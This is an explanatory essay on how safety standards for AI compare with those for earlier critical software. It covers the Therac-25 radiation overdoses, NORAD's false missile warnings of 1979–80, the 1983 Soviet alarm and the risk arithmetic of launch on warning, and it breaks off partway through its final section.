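# Safety standards for AI compared with those for nuclear command software, expert systems and other critical software

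## What it means to hold software to a safety standard

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill people or cause comparable harm. It flies aircraft, shuts down nuclear reactors, sets the dose on radiation machines and processes warnings of missile attack. Software has done such work for decades, with some failures. In 1979 and 1980, for example, American command computers produced false warnings of a Soviet nuclear strike. Companies and governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the same work, and critics disagree about whether AI faces a stricter or a laxer standard than older automation did. Deciding who is right requires a few terms from safety engineering and some care with the words "standard" and "stricter", which can each mean several things.

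### Hazards and failures

Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary*, using definitions from an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. The beam of a radiation machine is a hazard, but the program that controls it is not one by itself, because code cannot physically injure anyone. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concluded that software is safe or unsafe only in the context of its use, so nobody can determine whether it is safe by examining the code alone.

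Equipment can fail randomly, when a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time. It can also fail systematically, when a mistake in the specification, design or code causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, describes such a failure as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar removes that cause. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, using wording from an international technical report, states that a systematic failure occurs with a probability of 1 once certain conditions hold. Software does not wear out, so all failures of the software itself are systematic.

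A spare part helps against random failures but may do nothing against design errors. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket lost all guidance and attitude information 37 seconds after its main engine ignition sequence began. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system, the unit that tracks the rocket's motion. The rocket carried two of these units, one as a running spare, but their hardware and software were identical, so the spare had the same errors.

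Engineers can predict rates of random hardware failure with reasonable accuracy, but not rates of systematic failure, according to a note in the general standard IEC 61508. The note appears in the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*. The two kinds of failure are not perfectly distinct. In a post under the same title, Morgan (2018) called the standard's definition of random hardware failure incomplete, citing the case of a few stray photons that flip a bit in memory.

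### Checking a system

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in real conditions. A system can pass verification and still fail validation if the specification was wrong. According to Leveson, almost all software-related accidents came from flawed requirements, yet nearly all standards for safety-critical software concentrate on whether programmers implemented the requirements correctly.

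A safety case brings the results together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The argument is specific to that setting, so a good case for a machine in one hospital may be useless for the same machine elsewhere. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and organisations concerned with "AI safety" have taken over "safety case" and related terms and redefined them to require much less. If they are right, two documents called safety cases may not be comparable.

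### One task, three kinds of program

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) uses automatic emergency braking to contrast ordinary software with AI. The figures and rules below are invented for illustration.

In conventional software, a programmer writes explicit instructions. A car's braking program, for example, might divide the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed and brake if the result is below 1.5 seconds. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, the car would brake at 20 metres (1.33 seconds) but not at 30 metres (2 seconds). A reviewer can read the rule, object to the 1.5-second threshold, and test values on either side of it.

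An expert system draws conclusions by applying rules that its builders wrote down from human experts. The builders might interview experienced drivers and record that a wet road means a long stopping distance, and that a long stopping distance with a child ahead means braking early. A separate program applies whichever rules fit the situation and chains them together, so the system can conclude that it should brake early for a child on a wet road even though nobody wrote a rule for that case. Each rule is readable, but a few hundred of them can combine in ways that no expert foresaw.

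Machine learning replaces the written rules with fitted numbers. Engineers collect many recorded drives, mark each moment at which the car should have braked, and adjust the program's parameters until its outputs match the marks. In the simplest version the program computes a score

*s = w₁d + w₂v + b*

from the distance *d* and the closing speed *v*, and brakes when *s* is above zero. The fitting process chooses *w₁*, *w₂* and *b*. A system that works from camera images may have millions of such parameters, and usually no single one of them stands for "child" or "wet road". Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, comes out of machine learning too.

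For Lohn, the important difference between conventional software and AI is when the car's behavior is decided. The designer of conventional software decides it beforehand, in code that others can review and test, whereas an AI system determines its response during use, after testing and certification are over. Its failures are still not random, because a trained model is a program and gives the same output for the same input, mistakes included, unless its builders deliberately add randomness. But reviewers have no written rule to check that output against.

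### The Therac-25 and three meanings of "standard"

The "standard" for a piece of software can mean three things. The stated standard is what a rule, contract or law says the system must satisfy. The applied standard is what somebody checked before and during use. The safety record is how often the system failed in use and with what consequences. These three did not agree for the Therac-25, a machine that gave six patients massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

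*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the fullest account of those accidents. It draws on lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could not get the manufacturer's internal records on software development, so part of what they report about the standard applied to the software is inference.

The state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) brought the Therac-25 to market in late 1982. The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deep ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for direct treatment into a target, and a filter then greatly weakened the X-rays that came out. A turntable carried the equipment for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the filter would not be there to weaken it. Leveson calls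 this the basic hazard of dual-mode machines in *Medical Devices*.

On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against it. An interlock keeps a machine from operating unless its parts are in a safe state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and had software make many of the checks instead. One programmer developed that software over several years, starting from code for the still older Therac-6. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that it also contained routines from the Therac-20.

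The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only a pre-market notification, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on sale. That seems a weak requirement for a machine whose manufacturer had just moved safety functions from hardware into code.

AECL carried out a safety analysis in March 1983, using a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the events that could cause it and shows their probabilities. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, which are systematic, and left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They did include random computer errors caused by faulty components, alpha particles and electromagnetic noise. They gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, without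 justifying either figure.

Most of the testing covered the machine as a whole, and AECL later told the FDA that no single test plan or report for the software existed. The quality assurance manager told hospital users that the software had gone through 2,700 hours of testing. When they pressed him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. In 1987 the users complained that nobody independent had evaluated the code. The manager replied that two outside experts had reviewed it, but he could not name them.

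On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron, quickly corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a flaw in the code made it miss any correction begun and finished in that time. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The screen showed a dose far below the one prescribed and the message "Malfunction 54", which AECL, the manufacturer, had expected to use only during its own development work, according to Leveson. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations put the patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescribed 180. He died five months later. Another patient at the centre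 received an overdose in the same way on 11 April and died within three weeks.

This was a purely systematic failure. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked out the trigger with the operator and, after some practice, could produce the malfunction at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the trigger required fast typing.

The Therac-20's software contained the same mistake. At the University of Chicago, new students who edited the screen in unorthodox ways had been blowing the machine's fuses, as often as three times a week, ever since the centre acquired it. Nobody was hurt, because the protective circuits kept the beam off. This shows that safety is a property of the whole system, as Leveson and Turner insist. They also caution that the Therac-25 was unusual, because most computer-related accidents do not involve coding errors.

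In January 1987 a different flaw caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. A counter that could hold no number above 255 rolled over to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and the program skipped its check on the turntable when the counter was at zero. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications related to the overdose. Of the six patients who were overdosed, he was the third whose death Leveson and Turner connect with the machine.

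Six overdoses on eleven machines is a terrible record, but it took a long time to become apparent. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. A safety record is only as reliable as the reporting behind it, and American hospitals had no duty to report incidents until Congress changed the law in 1990. A government study found that the FDA knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. An unsupported safety claim by AECL also helped to suppress reports. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a switch, modified it, and claimed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude". When staff at Yakima saw a suspicious burn a few months later (this was an earlier accident at the same hospital), they ruled out the machine as the cause, partly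 because of that figure.

After the Tyler accidents, the FDA held the same machine to a much stricter standard. It declared the machine defective, demanded a documented test plan and repeatedly sent back AECL's corrective plan. In February 1987 it asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment. The final plan included a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after one abnormal pulse, whatever the software does.

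### What "stricter" can mean

A regulator can be stricter about software in several ways. It can lower the tolerated failure rate or require more kinds of evidence, such as a code inspection in addition to tests. It can also require more checking by people who do not work for the manufacturer, or impose heavier consequences after a failure, such as recalls, damages or a ban.

The strictness of a safety standard, the evidence that software meets it, the amount of independent checking and the consequences of failure can vary separately. The Therac-25 met an extremely strict standard, judged by the probabilities in its fault tree. But the evidence behind those probabilities was thin, and there was almost no independent checking. The consequences were fairly heavy once the FDA understood what had happened, with recalls, lawsuits and months out of routine use.

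The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, takes nearly the opposite approach. As Leveson describes it, safety decisions may be based only on observations, measurements or tests that someone can verify, not on estimates of the probability of future failure. SUBSAFE is therefore very strict about evidence but sets no failure rate of this kind. The Navy created it after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. Before then it had lost one submarine every three years on average, and in the next 54 years it lost none from the programme. This record doesn't show which part of the programme was responsible, but it is evidence against the idea that a standard without a number must be weak.

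Industries also combine these demands differently depending on the harm they fear. Lohn notes that nuclear power relies on analysis before a plant starts up, since one complete failure could be catastrophic, whereas developers of self-driving cars have put limited numbers on the road in confined areas and watched their performance. Carmakers face recalls and liability afterwards. In medicine, most candidate drugs fail the approval process. One system can therefore face a stricter version of one demand than another system does and a looser version of a second, so readers learn little from the word "stricter" unless they know which demand it refers to.

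A fair comparison between AI and older software has to hold the task and the possible harm constant. A program that points out a shadow on a scan to a radiologist is a poor match for one that turns on a radiation beam. A double standard means making different demands of two systems with no relevant difference between them, so nobody can allege one without a closer match.

A fair comparison also has to set stated standards beside stated ones and applied standards beside applied ones, because mixing them can produce almost any answer. In 2020 Lohn put the error rates of the best image classifiers above one in a hundred. Compared with AECL's figure of 10⁻¹¹, that makes the Therac-25's software look about a billion times more dependable, but researchers had measured the classifiers' error rates, while AECL had merely asserted its figure. The opposite mistake is to compare a present-day rulebook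 for medical AI with what AECL actually did in 1983, which makes AI appear to be held to a far stricter standard.

Sometimes there is no agreed failure rate for AI to compare with those set for older technologies. Khlaaf and West point out that no public body has yet settled how much risk from AI society should tolerate, as earlier generations did for nuclear power. In such cases, the comparison has to be based on evidence, independence and consequences instead.

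## False attack warnings from nuclear command computers

A failure in the computers that warn of nuclear attack could contribute to far more deaths than a faulty radiation therapy machine, which is a reason to hold them to a far stricter standard than AECL applied to the Therac-25. After several false alarms in 1979 and 1980, senators, auditors and military engineers investigated what the US Air Force had checked. The government has since declassified many of the records.

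### How the warning chain worked

Around 1980, the American warning system relied on two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars picked up the missile itself some minutes later. A heat source that resembled a missile would probably not also produce a radar track, so operators could check each kind of sensor against the other. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the system for the Armed Services Committee, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called this cross-check fundamental to the design. Operators had little time for it, because an intercontinental missile would arrive in about 30 minutes and one fired from a submarine could arrive sooner.

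Four command posts received the warnings: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon; and a reserve post in Maryland. The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars, which scanned for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data straight to all four. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and passed on the results. An officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays of a submarine missile attack, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD.

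NORAD's computer system was called 427M. It had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. One segment handled all incoming and outgoing messages, a second processed missile warnings, and a third tracked satellites. The 1979 alarm came from the missile warning segment, and the June 1980 alarms came from the message segment.

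When a reading looked threatening or ambiguous, the command posts held a conference call at one of three levels. Hart and Goldwater counted the calls up to 30 June 1980.

| Conference | What it meant | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers discuss a reading that does not look threatening, or a change to the sensors | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers evaluate a detection that might threaten North America | 78 | 69 |
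| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, join the call, and forces take first steps to protect themselves | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel join, including the president | 0 | 0 |

Nobody had called a missile attack conference in those years or before. The routine calls, which in early 1980 ran at nearly three times the 1979 rate, came from real physical events or from adjustments to the sensors. Two of the four threat assessment conferences also began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported the other case in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands to train its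 troops, and the possible impact points of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

The other two conferences, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, resulted from computer failures. GAO lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980, but a White House memo written that afternoon, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference. The senators' count is therefore probably right, though it starts too late to include a seven-minute threat assessment conference in June 1978. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) traced that one to a computer mistake in a radar system.

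The military kept no records of false warnings caused by computers or communications equipment before June 1980, so it is unclear how often they occurred. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that it might happen two or three times a year. The warning system's safety record was therefore partly guesswork, much like that of hospital equipment at the time.

### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

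The U.S. Space Force recounts that in November 1979 the staff at Cheyenne Mountain planned to test new attack warning software by simulating a world war on an off-line backup system. On 9 November the simulated data got into the operational side of the computer system and stayed there for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and the system automatically sent the warning to the other command posts.

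Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a top secret report, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that the staff at NORAD could not immediately tell that the attack was false and correctly began the procedures for a mass raid. But the satellites and radars were working normally, and the satellites showed no launches while the radars detected no missiles from submarines. Officials at SAC and the Pentagon, who had their own lines from the sensors, noticed contradictions within 60 seconds, and NORAD began to notice them after about a minute. According to Brown, the threat was finally judged false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives eight minutes after the test data appeared.

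In the meantime ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, though without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified records. Brown told Carter in a secret report, less than two weeks after the event, that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Kimball (2019) wrote that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown's report seems the better evidence.

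Newspapers soon reported, based on Pentagon briefings, that a NORAD employee had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, and many later accounts repeat this. The National Security Archive calls the story a distortion, because the simulation was software that NORAD was using to test the 427M, and nobody could explain why it moved onto the regular warning display. A tape may well have been involved, because in late November the State Department told NATO allies that part of a test tape had gone out by mistake and that the operator had made no error.

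NORAD's own investigators were less sure that the operator was to blame. Their board, modelled on those that investigate aircraft accidents, worked for four months and ran a last test on 14 February 1980. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force Chief of Staff that the investigators could not reproduce the exact failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The investigators therefore never established the cause given in the "wrong tape" story. That story also puts the blame on one employee, when the larger problem was that test data could reach the live display.

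On 14 March, Hartinger assured the Chief of Staff that NORAD now had stringent safeguards against a repetition. About a week earlier, test data had again passed as real on two occasions, both covered by memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, the computer of a PAVE PAWS radar that was not yet in service processed a simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia followed a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as real. The test teams recognised both errors immediately and no forces reacted, so the new precautions helped, but they had not kept test data out of the warning system.

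### The false missile counts of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered all alert crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. Then the display showed intercontinental missiles, and later the Pentagon received a warning of submarine-launched missiles.

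By this time all four command posts believed the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The conference also led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, as the procedure required, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers recognised the mistake because the sensors had detected nothing, the missile counts followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. UPI (2019) wrote that the military's computer network was authorised to launch bombers by itself, but Hart and Goldwater reported that only trained personnel could direct any action in response to a warning.

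NORAD then ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June the error came back, SAC and the Pentagon again received false warnings of missiles, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD switched to a backup computer.

The investigators traced the false counts to a 46-cent chip in a communications multiplexer, the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD continuously sent messages to check that its lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some zeros with twos at random, so a count of 000 could become 002 or 200. Ford Aerospace, a contractor on the system, concluded that the chip was the cause, but this was not entirely certain. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip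 fail again in tests.

If the investigators were right, the alarms combined a random failure, a chip that broke at an unpredictable time, with a systematic failure in the design. The designers had chosen a message format in which a single wrong digit turned a line check into a report of a nuclear attack, and the software did not adequately check outgoing messages against the data that went into them. NORAD's staff also had no display of what their system was sending, so they could truthfully tell SAC that they saw no missiles while their own equipment was reporting them.

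The best-known story about these alarms probably took place on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive dated these calls to 9 November 1979, but Kimball dated them to 3 June 1980. The June date better fits a call at three in the morning, and a chip turning zeros into twos could easily produce the number 2,200.

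Officials and analysts disagreed about how dangerous the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war, and defended SAC's order to start engines as a prudent way to protect the bombers. GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev privately complained to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The National Security Archive summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that officers might have launched bombers, or worse, if an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. False alarms would also be more dangerous for a country that planned to launch on warning, before any warhead had exploded.

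Hart and Goldwater also noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had established that the data were wrong, and they asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of false data. A warning system can fail by missing an attack too, and repeated false alarms make this more likely if operators learn to distrust their displays.

### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

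Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning satellites reported the launch of an American intercontinental missile, and then four more. The duty officer at the control centre near Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, later said that the computer had rated the warning as highly reliable. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and no missiles arrived.

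The usual explanation is that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds near an American missile field. Their designers had chosen orbits that would show a rising missile against the blackness of space, which normally avoided such reflections, but that night the sun, the satellite and the clouds were aligned in a way that produced one. The misleading data came from the sensors, whereas NORAD's false warnings in 1979 and June 1980 came from its computers while its sensors were working correctly.

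Petrov could not tell from the satellite data whether the attack was real. He later said he doubted the warning because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also admitted that he had not been certain.

### What the Air Force had checked

GAO warned the Air Force about the 427M in 1978. The Air Force took no effective action and accepted the deficient system in September 1979, according to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981). The first major false alarm came about two months later.

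According to GAO's timeline, NORAD typically allowed 12 months to convert the software for a new computer system and 6 months to complete testing. For the 427M, the conversion took 69 months, and NORAD expected the testing to take 26, until November 1981. Those 26 months would have started in September 1979, so the Air Force accepted the system just as its final period of testing began. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 all fell within that period.

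NORAD did much of this testing on the computers that were watching for missiles. Its officials had recognised the danger and recommended a separate computer for tests, but the Air Force refused for "lack of funds", as NORAD officers told Senator Hart after the November alarm. The Air Force later spent $16 million on a test facility outside the mountain. The earlier refusal is probably the clearest evidence that the standard applied in practice was weak, because the people responsible for the system had identified the hazard and asked for the remedy.

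The computers were poorly suited to the task. In 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force directed NORAD, over its objections, to use the standard machines of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System. These machines were not designed for real-time work, in which a program must respond within a fixed time. Programmers had to write more complex routines to get fast enough responses, which cost almost $3 million a year, nearly a quarter of NORAD's software resources. The machines also lacked capacity, and NORAD postponed 49 specific missile warning requirements without setting a date. GAO called this an attempt to "force-fit" users' requirements to a particular type of equipment. The Air Force Inspector General judged in 1980 that the 427M did not meet its users' needs, which amounts to a failure of validation.

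Management was also fragmented. In 1975 the work involved eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. In 1977 an independent review group recommended a single contracting manager, but the Air Force division in charge of development rejected the idea.

Hart and Goldwater put much of the blame on procurement law. They complained that the military bought computers for missile warning under the same procedures as computers for payroll and leave records, and wanted an exemption. GAO disagreed, and its timeline supports that view, because buying the 427M's equipment took a normal 34 months and the delays came afterwards. Air Force regulations had a separate procedure for specialised command and control computers, with longer planning. The Air Force originally meant to use this procedure for the 427M, but dropped the plan when the order came to use the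 standard machines.

Some of the software was developed carefully. Teledyne Brown Engineering audited parts of it after the June alarms and reported fairly favourable preliminary findings. Programmers could trace requirements through to test plans and reports, and they kept improvised patches to a minimum. A separate audit of more than 3,000 wires found wiring errors, which the Air Force corrected. But careful work on individual segments did not keep simulated data out of the live system or prevent a broken chip from causing false attack warnings. Most of this independent scrutiny came after the failures, as it did with the Therac-25.

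### The repairs and their limits

NORAD's repairs addressed the faults that the alarms had exposed. It moved software development and testing to the new facility, which began work in September 1980. It replaced the blank attack warnings on its lines with ordinary test messages and installed a display of everything it sent to the other command posts. New programs traced each message as it was prepared. Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short code from the contents of a message and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the two codes differ, the message changed on the way.

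SAC also changed its procedure. Its duty officer previously had to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensor data before doing so.

These measures did not end the problem. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) summarises auditors' testimony that false events "have not stopped", although NORAD had dealt with the faults that caused earlier ones. The command posts still used incompatible computers, and programmers found the software hard to change because its functions were not properly separated. An uninterruptible power supply for the central command post, which GAO had been asking for since before the 1979 alarm, was still due in November 1985.

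In 1982 a House committee called the attack warning system dangerously obsolete, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. attack warning system 'obsolete'* reported. That year the Defense Department promised Congress new computers by 1987, but by 1985 GAO expected modern equipment in 1992 at the earliest. The false alarms led only to investigations and specific repairs. A system that the Inspector General had judged a failure stayed in service for years, presumably because the country could not do without a warning system.

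### Whether an AI would have believed the simulation

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, uses the 1979 alarm as a warning about AI. He argues that an AI given the task of combining all early-warning data to decide whether an attack was under way would "almost certainly" have taken the November simulation for a real attack. He reasons that a realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so only someone who could look outside that data could have recognised the warning as false.

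The declassified record does not support this account of 1979. The simulation reached NORAD's warning computers and displays, but not the satellites, the radars or the direct lines from them to SAC and the Pentagon. Data from those sensors exposed the error. Brown's report mentions many anomalies, and the ones he describes are all conflicts between the sensors and NORAD's display. Working satellites showed no launches, and working radars detected none of the 200 missiles on the display. He cites no political intelligence and no knowledge of the test schedule. An AI that received all the sensor data would have received the same conflicting evidence, and even a simple rule could have flagged the conflict.

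Whether the AI would have been fooled depends on where it got its data. If it had used NORAD's processed output, after the point where the simulation entered, it would have received only data showing a convincing attack, and Lin would very likely be right. An AI with its own lines from the sensors would have had conflicting data, as the officers at SAC did, but it might still have resolved the conflict wrongly. Because a mass nuclear missile attack has never happened, its builders would have had to train it largely on simulations of the same kind as the November data.

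The incident of 6 March 1980 fits Lin's argument much better. The false data came from a satellite ground station and so entered the chain much closer to the sensor. People recognised the data as false because everyone involved had 72 hours' notice of the test, warning lights at NORAD showed that a test was in progress, and an open voice line connected the participants. None of this information was in the sensor data, and an AI without access to it would have had to wait for the radars to contradict the satellite. Knowledge from outside the sensors also helped in the case of Petrov's alarm.

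Lin's conclusion that AI could give leaders false confidence in a warning can therefore still hold after his example is corrected. The officers at SAC and the Pentagon could catch NORAD's mistake in under a minute because they had a second source that did not pass through NORAD's computers. If a single AI system processed all the data and sent every command post the same assessment, they would lose that second source, and an error in the system could reach every post at once. Keeping the direct lines, and people to watch them, would avoid this particular danger whether the central program was an AI or a successor to the 427M.

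## Launch on warning and the cost of a false alarm

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 sent bomber crews to their aircraft and put a few planes in the air. Unlike a nuclear missile launch, those responses could be reversed. The number of false warnings a country can tolerate therefore depends on how its leaders will respond to one.

### Before or after the first explosion

Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike once sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack, which means waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating. A country that waits may lose many of its weapons and possibly its leaders. But waiting protects it from retaliating because of a computer error. If a faulty chip causes a false warning of 200 missiles, no explosions will follow.

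Much of the pressure to launch on warning comes from missiles in silos. Silos don't move, so the enemy knows where they are and can destroy the missiles inside with accurate warheads. The owner has to launch before the attacking warheads land or expect to lose many of these missiles. Submarines at sea are hard to find, so they can wait. Bombers are vulnerable on the ground, but they can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false. The policy became practical as missiles became quicker to launch. The first American ones burned liquid fuel and could take up to 15 minutes to react, according to the National Security Archive, whereas the solid-fuelled Minuteman could launch in seconds.

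The Soviet Union depended heavily on its silo-based missiles. The main source on this is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a partly declassified top secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Around 1980, 95 percent of the silo missiles could launch within several minutes. Soviet bombers needed hours or days to prepare, and only 15 to 18 percent of the missile submarines were on patrol or on their way there. The Board thought the silos' high readiness made up for the low readiness of the bombers and submarines.

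Launch on warning has been a feature of American strategy since the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2019), and successive administrations kept a prompt-launch approach despite criticism that it risked accidental war. Officials have described the policy more cautiously. In a 1981 directive, President Reagan told the military not to rely on launching irrevocably when it learned of an attack. In 1997 an American official said that the policy was to confirm an attack by actual detonations, although the country was technically able to launch earlier. These accounts can both be true because a president can keep an option without planning to depend on it, but the designers of a warning system have to assume that a president might use it. China may also be moving towards launch on warning, a shift that the Pentagon described in its 2024 and 2025 reports on Chinese military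 power.

### How many minutes there are

For most of the Cold War, Soviet leaders had less warning of an intercontinental missile than the roughly 30 minutes American officials could expect. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board estimated that before the early 1980s Soviet radars gave about 13 minutes' notice of American land-based missiles. New long-range radars in 1981 and full satellite coverage of the American missile fields in 1983 raised this to about 30 minutes.

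In late 1983, however, NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. By Soviet calculations, this probably cut the warning time for an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes, less than before the improvements began. The calculation was partly wrong, because the Pershing II had a range of 1,800 kilometres and could not have reached Moscow from its planned sites. Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 kilometres.

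Even with the better sensors, the Board thought Soviet leaders would usually have no more than ten minutes to decide after confirming an attack. In that time they would have to confer, agree and send orders, probably while moving to an underground command post. American officials took almost six minutes to dismiss the simulated attack of November 1979. A check of that length would leave about 24 minutes if 30 were available, but only about two if eight were.

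More recently, Congress used the defence authorisation act for 2019 to require an assessment of options for giving the president more time to decide. Chambers, Warden and colleagues assessed them in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*. One worry they recorded was that the United States might launch on a false warning.

### Why most warnings would be false

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a warning is real. The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, that the warning system detects 99 percent of attacks, and that it gives one false alarm per thousand days. If *A* stands for an attack and *W* for a warning, then

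*P(A | W) = P(W | A) P(A) / [P(W | A) P(A) + P(W | not A) P(not A)]*

= (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.00099

Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, this system would on average face one attack and give a thousand false alarms, so about one warning in a thousand is real.

Better detection hardly changes this. Even if a system never missed an attack, about 999 in every thousand of its warnings would be false. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but they would have to be extremely rare. For a warning to be more likely real than false, the system could give no more than one false alarm in about 2,800 years. For a warning to be 99 percent likely to be real, it could give no more than one in about 270,000 years.

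A second sensor is an easier way to gain confidence. Suppose a radar also detects 99 percent of attacks and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing missiles that do not exist. If the radar confirms the first warning, the chance of a real attack rises from one in a thousand to about one in two. If it shows nothing, the chance falls to about one in 100,000. The officers who dismissed the November 1979 alarm reasoned roughly this way. The calculation assumes that the two sensors err independently, so it fails if a single fault or simulation can affect both.

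The chance that a warning is real also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If leaders in a crisis believe the daily chance of attack has risen to one in a thousand, the same warning from the same machine has about an even chance of being real. A false alarm rate that is harmless in a quiet year could therefore be very dangerous during a crisis.

### From a false alarm to a launch

A false alarm starts a war only if people fail to reject it and then act on it. The expected number of mistaken launches per year is

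*M = f × r × d*

where *f* is the number of false alarms per year, *r* is the chance that people fail to reject one in time, and *d* is the chance that doctrine then leads to a launch. The values in the table are again illustrative, although two false alarms a year is close to what NORAD's spokesmen guessed in 1980. Under a policy of riding out attacks, *d* is small but above zero, because a frightened leader might ignore the policy.

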